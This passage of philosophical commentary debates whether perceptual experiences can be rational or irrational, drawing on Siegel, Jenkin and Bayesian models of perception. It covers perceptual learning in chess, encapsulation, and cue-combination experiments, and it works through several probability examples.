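Ori Beck makes the most direct of these objections. He writes of the inferences that are supposed to produce experiences: "Only my sub-personal subsystems can (perhaps) draw them." If he is right, Jill's visual system may infer that Jack is angry, but Jill does not, so the inference doesn't bear on whether she is rational. Siegel replies that Beck assumes the point in dispute. In her view, the man in the post office shows that a process can feel like nothing and still be an inference that the person makes.

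This shows that Beck can't rely on how passive perception feels, but it doesn't show that the process behind Jill's experience is something she does. Siegel herself excludes many visual processes, such as the step from contrasts in light to the edges of objects, so she needs a way to distinguish them from the process in Jill's case. Finding the same mechanism in perception and in ordinary inference would not be enough. As she says in reply to another critic, remembering that one crossed a finish line and imagining it might use the same mechanism, but only the memory justifies believing that one crossed it.

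In *Rational Evaluability and Perceptual Farce*, she finds it promising to explain the difference by the fact that nothing else in the mind can change the step from contrasts to edges. By this test, the influence of a stored link between the shape of a banana and the colour yellow need not be arational, since the experiences that formed the link could also alter it. She finds this explanation more promising than one based on people's inability to state the assumptions behind the step from contrasts to edges. That can't be the difference, because people often can't state the assumptions behind their irrational beliefs either.

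Errol Lord defends a version of the taking condition on which the taking can be implicit. If it had to be conscious, the condition would rule out Jill's inference at once, since nobody consciously takes a fear to support an experience. A dog expects objects to move roughly as Newton's laws predict, and in that sense has a Newtonian conception of the world without any concept of force. Similarly, he suggests, the man in the post office implicitly conceives of the clerk's behaviour as a sign of kindness. Lord believes that this implicit conception explains the man's inference, but that the explanation does not extend to experiences.

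According to Siegel, implicit conceptions are too easy to have. The dog's expectations fit Newton's theory, but they fit just as well with a theory on which objects move because they want to. Similarly, someone who moves from one thought to another might be taking the first to support the second, or just accepting the second for the sake of argument. This is a serious problem if a conception consists only of expectations. But Melis's account of taking includes a readiness to give up the conclusion if one loses a premise, and Lord could add that to his own account. It might even help him exclude Jill. If her fear vanished and Jack's face still looked angry, her experience would not depend on her fear the way a conclusion should depend on a premise.

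Peter Railton agrees with Siegel that inference doesn't require taking, but thinks she says too little about what it does require. A rat that has learned a route through a maze by reinforcement will follow it even after someone moves the cheese. A rat that climbs out and runs straight across the top to the cheese seems to be using a map to infer a new path. Railton worries that Siegel's description of inference as a distinctive response to information would cover both rats. Siegel agrees that only the second rat infers, and welcomes his proposal that inference uses models of the world that can combine new information with old.

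Railton and Siegel disagree about what makes the use of such a model rational or irrational. Railton thinks it is an intention to figure something out, as when a woman tries to work out whether she can jump a puddle. Siegel agrees that such an intention is enough but denies that it is necessary, since the man in the post office did not intend to find out what the clerk was like. Her example shows that Railton's condition is too narrow. But if neither an intention nor a taking is required, it is harder to explain why the man's use of a model reflects on him while his visual system's detection of edges does not.

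### The red sphere

Adam Pautz objects to the Downgrade Thesis itself, so his objection concerns rationality and would hold even if people could infer their experiences. He imagines someone who hallucinates a red sphere because of an improper influence from her own mind. An ordinary perception of a real red sphere then replaces the hallucination, and she notices no change. It seems to Pautz that her justification for believing that there is a red sphere in front of her doesn't change either. But if the Downgrade Thesis is true, her justification must suddenly increase.

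Siegel doesn't deny that the example has some force, but she thinks it leaves out too much. Red spheres are useful for studying the structure of visual experience, where a person's history and social position rarely matter, but those things may matter a great deal to how rational the person is. The examples that persuaded Siegel come from the United States, where police officers and others have shot unarmed black men and boys and then won acquittal on the ground that they reasonably believed themselves in danger. Crowds have protested that the fear was not reasonable. Siegel asks whether the protesters should change their minds if they learned that a shooter had hallucinated a gun or a menacing look because of his racist outlook. She thinks they should not, and that it would hardly matter to them whether the racism had affected only his beliefs or his experience too.

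This is a strong reason not to treat the experience as an excuse, but it doesn't quite settle the dispute with Pautz. He can say that the protesters are right to condemn the racist outlook that produced the experience, and that the shooter's belief about what he saw may still have been justified when he formed it. Siegel answers that self-defence law makes it difficult to separate the two, because an experience of a threat can do much to justify violence. If the shooter's experience justified as much as such experiences usually do, it is unclear why he lacked a reason to defend himself. Pautz would have to show that the shooter went wrong at some point after the experience and before the shot.

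Pautz also asks which standards for beliefs apply to experiences. A person who believes contradictory things is in some way irrational, but a person whose experience presents contradictory things may not be. Siegel agrees, and points out that there are several kinds of standard, including some for coherence among a person's states and others for how she responds to evidence. Experiences could be exempt from the first kind and still be subject to the second.

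Lord takes a position between theirs. He agrees with Siegel that hijacked experiences have an epistemic flaw, which he calls a vice, but he thinks they are arational. The vice is a disposition to represent what isn't there. Siegel objects that everyone is disposed to see the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal, and that this isn't a vice. She also asks how an experience could manifest an epistemic vice without making the person less rational. Lord might answer that Jill was already less rational because of her unfounded fear, and that also faulting her for seeing an angry face would count the same mistake twice. But if the fear had merely led her to believe that Jack was angry, we would readily criticise both the fear and the belief.

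## Can perception respond to reasons?

The woman at the pond knows that her stick is straight, but it still looks bent. Many philosophers think this shows why experiences can't be irrational. Beliefs can change when the reasons change, but no reason will change how the stick looks, so it seems wrong to call its look irrational. Calling it rational seems equally wrong, since her reasons played no part in producing it. According to this argument from illusions, perception is arational because it does not respond to reasons.

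This argument depends on a claim about the visual system, which psychologists can test, and on an assumption about how soon something must change to count as responding. Unlike the objections of Beck and Sosa, it doesn't depend on who draws an inference or how passive seeing is.

### What the visual system can't use

Quilty-Dunn's *Attention and Encapsulation* explains the claim that vision is informationally encapsulated in terms of stores of information. When the visual system works out the shape of a shaded surface, it relies on the principle that light comes from above and slightly to the left. That principle belongs to the visual system's own store, whether the brain represents it or the processing merely conforms to it. The woman's knowledge of refraction is outside that store.

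Persistent illusions are the main evidence for encapsulation. They show that some knowledge doesn't reach some visual processing, but not that beliefs never do. In some experiments, for example, grey bananas look slightly yellow to people, possibly because they know that bananas are usually yellow. Philosophers call such an influence cognitive penetration. Zenon Pylyshyn, who defended encapsulation in 1999, described it as an effect of thought on perception in which the contents of the two are suitably related, as a thought about yellow is related to seeing yellow.

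Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued in 2016 that the supposed cases of cognition affecting perception can be explained in other ways. People's judgments may have changed rather than their experiences, which could also explain why Payne's participants called tools guns. Or people may have attended to something different. Someone who moves her eyes because of a belief will see something new, but only because her visual system receives new input. Firestone and Scholl think at least some shifts of attention without eye movements work the same way.

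Their critics reply that attention does more than select inputs. A person looking through a drawer for a red shirt attends to a colour rather than a place, which apparently requires her visual system to have processed the red already. Christopher Mole cites an experiment by Kravitz and Behrmann (2011) in which a cue on one object helped people identify letters on that object and at other objects of the same colour or shape. He concludes that attention operates within perceptual processing and not just before it. Firestone and Scholl have some sympathy with this objection but consider it too abstract so far to outweigh the experimental evidence.

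Quilty-Dunn replies that attention never breaches encapsulation, even when it operates inside perception. Someone looking at what seems to be a mess of black and white patches may suddenly see a Dalmatian when a friend says there is one. Her knowledge of Dalmatians guides her attention, which changes how the visual system groups the patches. But the visual system still draws only on its own store of information, even though it is affected by a process that uses her knowledge of Dalmatians.

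This defence saves encapsulation but makes it less relevant to rationality. Suppose Jill's fear draws her attention to a slight tightness around Jack's mouth, which makes his face look angry to her. On Quilty-Dunn's account, this does not breach encapsulation, but one could still criticise the fear's influence. He accepts this, and thinks philosophers should discuss encapsulation separately from how much support perception gives to beliefs. The argument from illusions conflates the two. It needs the premise that perception cannot respond to reasons in any way, but encapsulation rules out only one way, in which the visual system draws on the person's beliefs while she looks.

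### Learning to see a chess move

Jenkin, in *Perceptual Learning and Reasons-Responsiveness* (2022), argues that perception can respond to reasons by a slower route, perceptual learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Learning* (2017) defines this, roughly, as a long-lasting change in perception that results from practice or experience. The definition excludes short-lived effects, such as rocks seeming to drift after one has stared at a waterfall. It also excludes learning a fact by looking, such as that there is a cup on the table. One kind of perceptual learning lets people distinguish things that used to seem the same. For example, Logan, Lively and Pisoni (1991) trained six native speakers of Japanese to hear the difference between English "r" and "l" more reliably.

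Jenkin focuses on unitization, in which people come to perceive several things as one unit. A reader of English can remember "elephantumbrellakitchen" after a glance because it consists of three words, while someone who doesn't know English has to remember twenty-three letters.

Chess masters seem to group pieces into familiar patterns. Chase and Simon (1973) let players look at a chessboard for five seconds and then asked them to reconstruct it from memory. Masters did far better than novices. But when experimenters put the pieces on the board at random, as Adriaan de Groot had done in earlier research, masters did as badly as novices. So masters don't simply have better memories, even for chess pieces. They apparently do better because a few familiar patterns are easier to remember than two dozen separate pieces.

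Jenkin's example of such a pattern is a castling, a move in which the king and a rook move together. She describes two stages:

- In the first, the player repeatedly sees the king and rook in certain places and believes, because she knows the rules, that she can castle. Her visual system gradually stores a rule that pieces in those places form a castling.
- In the second, her visual system registers where the pieces are and applies the stored rule, and she sees a castling.

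In the second stage, the learner needn't be thinking about the rules, so her visual system can remain encapsulated from her present beliefs, although its store now includes something she learned from past beliefs. Jenkin (2023), in *Perceptual Learning*, points out that even Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of encapsulation, allowed for such gradual changes. Others, including Paul Churchland and Dustin Stokes, count them as cognitive penetration. Jenkin's argument works on either description, which is a considerable advantage over arguments that need a belief to alter an experience immediately.

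### Do masters see differently?

Jenkin offers several findings against the sceptical view that the board looks the same to everyone and masters are just quicker to judge which moves are available. Bilalić and colleagues (2011) found that masters looking at chessboards have more activity than novices in the fusiform face area, a brain region that also contributes to recognising faces, birds and cars. Eye-tracking studies show that masters look at fewer places on the board and take in more at each glance. Saariluoma (1991, 1992) studied blindfold chess, in which players only hear the moves. A second task that required mental images made players worse at reconstructing the board, but one that required remembering words did not.

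These findings make it likely that the skill is visual, but they are weaker evidence about how the board looks to a master. Brain activity involved in recognising a pattern might follow the experience without changing it, and Saariluoma's players had no board in view. Jenkin accepts that Saariluoma's results do not show whether the grouping occurs in visual processing or in visual working memory, which holds what one has just seen or imagined. She counts both as perception. A philosopher who thinks that experience is complete before working memory takes over could accept all the data and still deny that masters' experiences have changed.

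### A reason or only a cause?

Even if the experiences have changed, they may not have changed in response to reasons. Worrying about the reasons for and against a new job can give someone a headache, but the headache isn't based on those reasons. For Jenkin, a state is based on a reason when it arises because of the support that the reason gives it. She also accepts, for the sake of argument, that the process behind the state must be able to change how it works when the person acquires new reasons.

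The master's experience appears to meet these conditions. The positions of the pieces, together with the stored rule, support the conclusion that there is a castling, just as they would if a friend read out the positions and she looked up the rule in a book. If she had learned a version of chess in which bishops move sideways, she would have stored different rules and would see different patterns. Jenkin concludes that the master's experience is justified, and that a middling player who sees the wrong pattern, contrary to what her stored rules support, has an unjustified experience.

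The example also shows how a justified experience can mislead. A player cannot castle once her king has moved, even if it has returned to its square, and the positions of the pieces don't show whether it has moved. A master who remembers moving her king might still see castling as an available move, much as the woman still sees a bent stick.

An associationist could explain the learning more simply, by saying that the master's visual system groups pieces that have often appeared together, regardless of the rules of chess. Jenkin replies that players see the whole board at once, so the fact that pieces appear together can't by itself explain why players store some arrangements and not others. She admits that more sophisticated theories of association, which take account of attention and how well one event has predicted another, might explain this. But she thinks those theories describe processes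 rich enough to count as responding to reasons.

That admission weakens the contrast she needs. The same theories apply to rats that learn to expect a shock after a tone, and few people would call every conditioned fear a response to reasons. An experiment could help separate the two explanations. Two groups would watch the same thousand positions from an unfamiliar board game, one after learning the rules and the other without ever learning them. If only the first group came to see legal moves as units, their beliefs would explain the difference. If both groups learned the same patterns, association would be enough to explain the learning.

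Jenkin also has to show that the chess master herself responds to the reasons, and not just a part of her brain. She argues that the whole learning process belongs to the master because it begins with experiences and beliefs that clearly belong to her and ends with another such experience. But the same reasoning would apply to digestion, since a meal begins with a person deciding to eat and ends with her feeling full, and digestion isn't something she does for reasons. Jenkin adds that we give the master credit for her expert eye, which we wouldn't do if she had seen the move by luck. But we also give a runner credit for the strong heart she built by training, without supposing that her heart responds to reasons. The chess case differs from both of these because what the player believes about the game appears in what her visual system later represents, and this is a better ground for Jenkin's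 conclusion than either of her arguments.

Her conclusion is also limited, because she thinks the case is weaker for simple perceptions that do not result from learning, and the bent look of the stick is one of these. Pointing out that vision in general can learn may not help her, since vision consists of many subsystems, and the one that learns chess patterns may not be the one that makes the stick look bent. So the argument from illusions fails as an argument about all perception, though it may succeed for illusions like this one.

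### What perceptual learning is for

The philosopher Kevin Connolly gives perceptual learning a more modest role. On his "offloading view", its function is to transfer tasks from thought to perception, so that people can think about something else. Telegraph operators, for instance, first hear Morse code letter by letter and have to work out the words. With practice they hear whole words and phrases, and can think about what the message means.

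In *The function of perceptual learning*, Jenkin (2023) argues that perceptual learning has the function of improving perception itself, and that freeing up thought is a bonus. Her main evidence comes from creatures with little thought to free up. Galati, Hock and Bhatt (2016) found that babies aged three and a half months couldn't at first tell apart faces that differed in the spacing of their features, but could after seeing a series of faces with varied spacing. Guppies can also learn to discriminate colours and shapes, and it is hard to believe that the function of this learning is to free up thought.

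This is good evidence that offloading isn't the function of all perceptual learning. But Connolly's view poses little threat to the claim that perception responds to reasons. An office manager who delegates a decision to an assistant doesn't make it arbitrary. Likewise, a chess player who offloads the search for moves onto her vision may still have experiences that her knowledge supports.

The babies and guppies are more awkward for Jenkin's own 2022 argument. The chess player's visual system learns from her beliefs about the rules, which are clearly reasons, whereas a baby has no beliefs about how far apart eyes should be. Jenkin can answer that experiences provide reasons too, so seeing many faces could support a new way of grouping them. But then the support comes only from what the baby has repeatedly seen, which makes it harder to distinguish responding to reasons from absorbing regularities.

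People also learn regularities that mislead them. Someone who watches lips form one syllable while the sound of another plays may hear a third, because she has learned which sounds go with which lip movements. Jenkin gives a more troubling example from Eberhardt and colleagues (2004), who found that making people think of crime drew their visual attention to black faces. If television crime reports helped form that habit, a slanted sample shaped the viewers' perception. Perception may still respond to reasons, since people also respond to slanted samples when they form beliefs, but learning alone doesn't guarantee that an experience is justified.

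### Sharper but no truer

Szpiro, Burlingham and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual learning improves discrimination but does not reduce distortions in appearance*, used moving dots to test whether things look more as they really are as people get better at a visual task. On each trial, some of the dots drifted together in a direction slightly above or below horizontal while the rest moved at random. In one task, people said whether the drift was above or below horizontal. In the other, they turned a line to match the direction they saw. People normally exaggerate such slight slopes, so a drift of 4 degrees might look like one of 12.

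Twenty-one people took both tests twice, four days apart. On the three days in between, seven practised the first task, seven practised the second and seven did not practise. Those who practised did 720 trials a day, and nobody was ever told whether an answer was right.

Both kinds of practice made people better at telling up from down. They also needed fewer of the dots to move together to reach the same accuracy:

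- practice at matching the line: from 48.8 to 34.3 per cent of the dots
- practice at up or down: from 47.1 to 33.1 per cent
- no practice: from 47.3 to 44.9 per cent, a difference that chance could explain

The exaggeration did not shrink with practice. For 13 of the 14 people who practised, the directions they reported on the correct side of horizontal came no closer to the truth, and for seven of them the reports moved significantly further away. This worsening may not be due to practice, because two of the seven people who did not practise also drifted further from the truth, and the difference between the groups was just short of statistical significance. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that practice did not correct the distortion than that practice made it worse.

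Szpiro and colleagues explain the result with a model in which people first decide, without being asked to, whether the dots are going up or down, and then ignore any evidence on the other side. Suppose the evidence about a drift of 4 degrees is spread evenly from −4 to 12 degrees:

all the evidence: average (−4 + 12) ÷ 2 = 4 degrees

only the evidence above horizontal: average (0 + 12) ÷ 2 = 6 degrees

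This step alone would make the exaggeration shrink with practice, because sharper evidence would seldom cross the horizontal line. The model therefore includes two further assumptions, that more neurons respond to directions near horizontal than to others and that later processing does not adjust for this. Practice then strengthens the response to the trained directions, which makes up and down easier to tell apart and pushes the estimates away from horizontal.

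Nobody told the participants that their estimates were too steep, so they had no reason to correct them, and the finding doesn't show that perception ignores reasons. It does count against treating improvement in a task as a sign that experience has become more accurate or better justified, because the model accounts for much of the improvement without including anything that works like a reason. So Jenkin needs cases like chess, in which what people learn depends on what they know. It isn't enough for her argument that people learn to discriminate sounds, faces or moving dots.

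We can learn more about experience from the finding if the estimates reflect how the motion looked. Szpiro and colleagues leave open whether the hidden decision is conscious, and people might have deliberately set the line to agree with it. That is less likely to be the whole explanation because, in an earlier study, training also increased the exaggeration in people's eye movements as they followed the dots. To test Jenkin's view directly, researchers could tell people that they see slopes as too steep and then train them for several weeks. But people might learn to turn the line less without any change in what they saw, which is why Szpiro and colleagues avoided giving feedback.

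### The friend with a headache

A man knows that his friend is frowning because she has a headache. He glances up at her and automatically believes that she is angry. Jenkin (2025), in *Encapsulated Failures*, uses this example to introduce a question about beliefs, which nearly everyone agrees can be irrational. She assumes that a person's beliefs ought to respond to all the relevant reasons that he has. The man has the headache as a reason, since he can use it for other purposes, such as offering his friend an aspirin. But the system that detects emotions in faces is encapsulated and can't use it. Jenkin compares three views of such failures, which have the following results for the man:

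- On Lenience, beliefs need not respond to reasons when encapsulation prevents it. The man's belief is not irrational at all.
- On Austerity, encapsulation makes no difference. His belief is as irrational as it would be if he had ignored the headache out of laziness or spite.
- On Architectural Sensitivity, which Jenkin defends, his belief is irrational, but less so the more encapsulated the system that produced it.

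Encapsulation mitigates only the failures it causes. If the man keeps thinking about his friend for ten minutes, remembers the headache and still concludes that she is angry, then on Jenkin's view encapsulation does not mitigate his failure.

She says that the degree of irrationality is "inversely proportional" to the degree of encapsulation, but this can't be literally true. If doubling one always halved the other, a perfectly encapsulated system would still produce slightly irrational beliefs, and she holds that it would produce none. A simple formula that fits what she says, with both quantities running from 0 to 1, is:

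irrationality = 1 − encapsulation

Encapsulation depends on which information a system can use, how often, how quickly, in what situations and with how much effort. Jenkin gives no way to combine these into one number, so her view can rank clear cases but can't measure how irrational the man is.

### Does encapsulation reduce irrationality?

Jenkin argues that her view fits our judgments about cases better than the other two. She cites the philosopher David Lewis as a counterexample to Lenience. Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He kept these beliefs in separate compartments, as Cherniak would expect of anyone with a human memory, but they were plainly irrational. A defender of Lenience can reply that Lewis only had to think of all three together to see the problem. His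 compartments did not prevent him from responding to his reasons the way the visual system prevents the woman at the pond from responding to hers.

Jenkin's chess example avoids this reply. An amateur knows the rules and has played for years, but has never learned to see castlings. He looks over a board that contains one, doesn't see it, and believes it isn't there. Jenkin finds his belief irrational even though his encapsulated vision produced it. But he has the time and the knowledge to work out the position in his head. If we criticise him for not doing so, we are criticising his thinking, which isn't encapsulated. To isolate the failure of his vision, we would have to imagine he had only a second to look, and then he seems unpractised rather than irrational.

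Jenkin argues against Austerity by comparing two employees who have won praise and pay rises. One believes that she is doing well but feels like a fraud, while the other feels confident but believes that her employer is about to sack her. The second seems more irrational, which Jenkin explains by claiming that emotion is more encapsulated than belief. But the first employee's faulty state is an emotion and the second's is a belief, so the second may seem more irrational simply because we hold beliefs to a higher standard.

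The example of the friend with the headache allows a fairer comparison, because the man could come to believe that she is angry either from a glance or after ten minutes of brooding. The belief from the glance does seem less irrational, as Jenkin's view predicts, but it is also brief, and he corrects it as soon as he thinks. Suppose instead that the phone rang, he forgot the headache for a moment, and he reasoned his way to the same belief. That lapse seems about as minor, although no encapsulated system caused it. So the belief may be excusable because he holds it only briefly and hardly relies on it.

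Jenkin's claims about the stick are also in tension. She thinks that anyone who looks at it automatically believes for a moment that it is bent, whatever else they know. She objects to Austerity that this belief doesn't seem irrational, but her own view makes it very weakly irrational. The difference is small, but it concerns whether encapsulation removes the irrationality or only reduces it. The woman at the pond would probably say that she never believed the stick was bent, only that it looked bent. Jenkin allows that some philosophers would call the state a passing thought and not a belief.

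### From beliefs to experiences

*Encapsulated Failures* concerns beliefs so that Jenkin needn't assume that experiences can be rational or irrational. But she also applies her view to emotions, and nothing in it seems to prevent extending it to experiences. If the friend's face itself looks angry to the man, for example, we could ask how irrational that experience is.

But Architectural Sensitivity only determines how far to reduce a charge of irrationality, not whether the charge makes sense. Nothing a person knows affects a sneeze, so the formula gives it an irrationality of 0, the same score as a belief from a perfectly encapsulated system. Yet the sneeze is arational, whereas the belief is open to assessment and fully excused. To apply the view to experiences, we first need an independent reason to think that they are open to assessment, such as Siegel's thesis or Jenkin's argument from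 perceptual learning. Jenkin's argument would cover only experiences that learning has shaped, which might include how a familiar face looks but probably not the bent stick.

### Ought implies can

Much of lenience's appeal comes from the principle that "ought" implies "can", which Cherniak also relied on. When the man glances up, he can't make his emotion-detecting system take account of his headache, so it seems that his belief isn't required to respond to the headache either.

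Jenkin answers that encapsulated systems can respond to reasons, given enough time and training. People have no direct control over what their perceptual systems learn, but they can choose what to look at, practise attending to certain features and reward themselves for success. She adds that we criticise people for favouring their own group, although this tendency is deep-rooted and involuntary.

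But being able to learn something by next year isn't the same as being able to do it now. Someone who knows no Finnish could learn it, but that doesn't oblige her to answer a stranger in Finnish this afternoon. At most, she ought to have taken lessons. Similarly, the possibility of training gives the man a reason to practise reading his friend's face, and perhaps opens him to criticism if he never does. It doesn't show that his first mistaken glance violated a requirement.

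Jenkin could reject the principle for rationality, as Feldman and Conee do in the case of the mother and her son. People could then fall short of rational standards through no fault of their own, just as a candidate can get low marks in an exam without being at fault. But if inability doesn't matter, it is unclear why encapsulation should reduce irrationality at all, and Austerity looks more attractive. Jenkin denies that her view is about control. She points out that people can control what they see by shutting their eyes, although vision is encapsulated, and that stereotypes can influence their reasoning against their will, although reasoning is not encapsulated. These examples show that encapsulation is different from lack of control, but they don't explain why encapsulation should count as an excuse when it doesn't prevent a person from doing better.

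Siegel distinguishes a person's blameworthiness from the rational standing of his belief. We can easily accept that encapsulation makes the man less blameworthy, but Jenkin needs the stronger claim that it makes his belief less irrational. Our sympathy for the man may be affecting how we judge his belief.

Her view is most persuasive when there has been time to learn. If the friend has had a migraine every month for ten years, frowning the same way each time, and the man still sees anger whenever he looks up, he has failed to learn something despite over a hundred chances. His mistake seems worse than that of a colleague who meets the frown for the first time, even though both men's visual systems may be equally unable to use the fact about the headache at the moment of looking. The men differ in what they could have learned by then, and a system that had permanently stopped learning could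 no longer meet a test based on that difference.

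## Is perception rational because it handles uncertainty well?

The man who still sees anger in his friend's migraine frown has learned too little from ten years of looking at her. But people usually see very well, even though the light reaching their eyes is compatible with many scenes. Many psychologists explain this by saying that perception handles uncertainty much as an ideal reasoner would. If so, perception might be rational because it performs well, whether or not anyone can revise an experience or notice how it came about.

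### Helmholtz's unconscious inference

Hermann von Helmholtz, a German physicist and physiologist, gave this idea its classic form in the nineteenth century. If a woman presses gently on the outer corner of her closed eye, she sees a spot of light on the side near her nose. Her finger has excited the outer part of the retina, where light from the nose side usually lands. Helmholtz thought that all perception works like this, and that people see whatever would normally have affected their nerves in that way.

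Helmholtz called the process unconscious inference because it has the same result as reasoning from an effect to its probable cause. The woman isn't aware of reasoning, and knowing about her finger doesn't make the light go away, but he didn't take the persistence of an illusion as evidence against inference. However, he was comparing results, and different kinds of processes can have the same result.

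### Bayes's rule

Modern versions of the idea use a rule from probability theory, which came up earlier when we asked how much Jack's angry look should tell Jill. Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, writes it as follows, where w is a possible state of the world and E is the evidence:

P(w given E) = P(E given w) × P(w) ÷ P(E)

P(w) is the prior, the probability of that state before the evidence comes in. P(E given w) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the world were in that state. The result is the posterior, the probability of the state after the evidence comes in. Dividing by P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, makes the posteriors of all the possible states add up to 1.

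One of Davis's examples of everyday uncertainty is whether a pair of trousers is black or dark blue. Suppose that 8 in 10 of a woman's dark trousers are black. In the dim light of her bedroom, a pair looks faintly bluish, as her black trousers do 3 times in 10 and her blue ones 6 times in 10:

black: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24

blue: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

probability of black: 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.12) ≈ 0.67

A blue pair is twice as likely as a black pair to look bluish in that light, but a pair that looks bluish is still more likely to be black because she owns far more black pairs.

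On a Bayesian account of vision, the prior might be an expectation that light comes from above or that objects move slowly. The likelihood is how probable a response in the visual system is given each possible scene, since the response varies from moment to moment even when the object doesn't change. The posterior is how probable each scene is given the response.

To choose an action, a Bayesian model also needs a number for how bad each kind of mistake is, called its loss. If the woman is dressing for a funeral, wearing blue might have a loss of 5 and looking for another pair a loss of 1. Wearing the trousers has an expected loss of 0.33 × 5, or about 1.7, so she should look for another pair, even though she rightly thinks that these are probably black. A model that predicts people's answers in an experiment therefore combines the rationality of belief with the rationality of action, the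 two kinds distinguished at the outset.

### Sight and touch

The best evidence for the Bayesian account comes from experiments in which people use two senses at once. Suppose a woman is both looking at a block and holding it. Sight suggests that it is 10 cm tall, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, which measures how much such estimates typically vary. Touch suggests 12 cm, with a standard deviation of 2 cm. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and no height was more probable beforehand, Bayes's rule tells her to weight each estimate by 1 divided by its variance, which is the square of the standard deviation:

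sight: variance 1, weight 1 ÷ 1 = 1

touch: variance 4, weight 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25

best estimate: (1 × 10 + 0.25 × 12) ÷ 1.25 = 10.4 cm

variance of the best estimate: (1 × 4) ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.8

The combined estimate stays close to that of the more reliable sense, but it is more precise than sight alone because even the less reliable sense adds some information.

Ernst and Banks (2002) tested this prediction. *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev and Denison, 2018) calls their study a classic example of such research. Four people judged which of two ridges was taller. They saw each ridge through stereo glasses and felt it between finger and thumb, using devices that pushed back as a solid object would. This setup let Ernst and Banks make the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 mm, on a ridge averaging 55 mm, without any of the four noticing. Ernst and Banks could also make sight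 less reliable by scattering the dots that formed the picture.

They first measured how well people did with each sense alone. People could reliably detect a height difference of about 8.5 per cent by touch. By sight, they could detect a difference of 4 per cent when the picture was clear, but only 20 per cent when it was noisiest. These figures imply that sight should get about 82 per cent of the weight with a clear picture and about 15 per cent with the noisiest one. When people used both senses, the weights came out close to these predictions. The amount of noise changed at random from trial to trial and each ridge was present for only a second, so people must have adjusted the weights very quickly, and they did so without being told whether their answers were right.

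The averages alone wouldn't prove that people combine the senses. In the block example, someone who relied entirely on sight four times in five and entirely on touch the fifth time would also average 10.4 cm, but the variance of her estimates would be 2.24 instead of 0.8. Ernst and Banks found that people using both senses were about as precise as the formula predicts, which switching can't explain.

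### Where people fall short

Results like these led some researchers to describe human perception in general as close to optimal. Rahnev and Denison collected the evidence against that claim and found departures from the standard models in almost every kind of perceptual task.

People do not always combine cues optimally. When they had to locate something they could both see and hear, they relied on sight more than its reliability warranted. In several other studies, people did no better with two cues than with one. Rahnev and Denison suspect that researchers underreport such failures because they usually set out to find optimal behaviour.

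Averages can also hide individual biases. In one experiment, 17 people each completed four sessions of 480 trials, judging whether a striped pattern was tilted clockwise or anticlockwise. The task gave no reason to favour either answer, but Rahnev and Denison found a significant bias in 57 of the 68 sessions, and people's biases stayed fairly stable from day to day. If some people favour one answer and others favour the opposite one, the group can look unbiased even though nearly everyone in it is biased.

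Children don't combine cues optimally until they are about ten. In one study, though, they did better than adults when two visual cues to the slant of a surface disagreed, because the adults had merged the cues so thoroughly that they could no longer use either on its own. Doing well at one task may make a system worse at another, so it is hard to say how well it performs overall.

Rahnev and Denison think it means nothing to call perception optimal or suboptimal until someone specifies the priors, likelihoods and costs, so they don't conclude that it is suboptimal. They also think researchers have chosen these assumptions too freely. For example, a woman in an experiment who answers "left" whatever she sees is answering optimally if she is certain in advance that everything moves left. The complete class theorem, which they cite, shows how general this problem is. Roughly, any decision rule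 is optimal under some prior if no other rule beats it in every case. So it is easy to find a prior that makes someone's behaviour look rational, and harder to show that she has that prior.

Rahnev and Denison's article drew 27 commentaries, some of which defended optimality. One defence was that optimality is not an arbitrary assumption, because evolution favours creatures that act in the best possible way. But natural selection can only act on the variants that happen to arise, and it favours survival and reproduction, which do not always require accurate perception. A more modest defence was that optimality has proved useful as a hypothesis. Rahnev and Denison can accept much of this, since they think comparison with an optimal model helps when the model's assumptions are explicit and researchers go on to test them.

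### The smaller box feels heavier

A more awkward case is the size-weight illusion. If someone lifts two boxes of equal weight but different sizes, the smaller one feels heavier. Larger things usually weigh more, so a prior based on experience should have the opposite effect. Suppose that both boxes weigh 200 g and that, from their sizes, a man expects 300 g and 100 g. If his expectations get a fifth of the weight, he should feel something like this:

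large box: 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 300 = 220 g

small box: 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 100 = 180 g

But he says the small box is heavier. His experience departs from the true weights in the opposite direction from the Bayesian answer, which is why some psychologists call the illusion anti-Bayesian.

*The Size-Weight Illusion is not anti-Bayesian after all* (Peters and colleagues, 2016) argues that the simple model leaves out density. On this account, people also infer how dense the objects are, and both size and inferred density affect how heavy one object feels compared with another. A small box that weighs as much as a large one must be denser, and its inferred density can have a stronger effect than its size.

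*Visual-haptic weight illusions are explained by efficient coding* offers a different explanation. In efficient coding, a sensory system is most precise for the things it encounters most often. Size and weight usually go together, so the system should be most precise for objects whose weight suits their size. Small, heavy objects are rare, and the system registers their weight less precisely the further it is from normal. This uneven precision can push the estimate away from the expected value, so that the small box feels heavier than it is and the large one lighter.

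Both explanations keep Bayes's rule but change its inputs, and this is the freedom that worries Rahnev and Denison. That doesn't make either explanation wrong. The efficient-coding account, for instance, also predicts how precisely people will judge the weights of different objects, which researchers can test separately from the illusion. But when two quite different sets of assumptions can each make a Bayesian model fit the same apparent violation, a good fit is weak evidence that perception is rational.

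### Doing well with limited means

Another defense of perception lowers the standard for rationality. Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, introduced bounded rationality in the 1950s as an alternative to the perfectly informed agent of economic theory. Simon's creatures "satisfice", meaning they take the first option that is good enough. Davis describes a more recent version, resource-rational analysis, which is about how a mind should divide limited time, memory and effort among its tasks. On this view, a mind should keep working on a problem only as long as the gain in accuracy is worth the resources it uses.

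Suppose a first glance at an object gives an estimate with a variance of 4, further glances reduce the variance in proportion to their number, and each glance costs 1:

one glance: 4 + 1 = 5

two glances: 2 + 2 = 4

three glances: 1.33 + 3 = 4.33

Two glances give the lowest total. A third would improve the estimate, but a creature would not be careless to stop at two. Many apparent mistakes may have this explanation. But Davis cautions that a limited mind should not always try to approximate Bayes's rule, because some approximations take too much work and a simple rule of thumb sometimes does better with the same resources.

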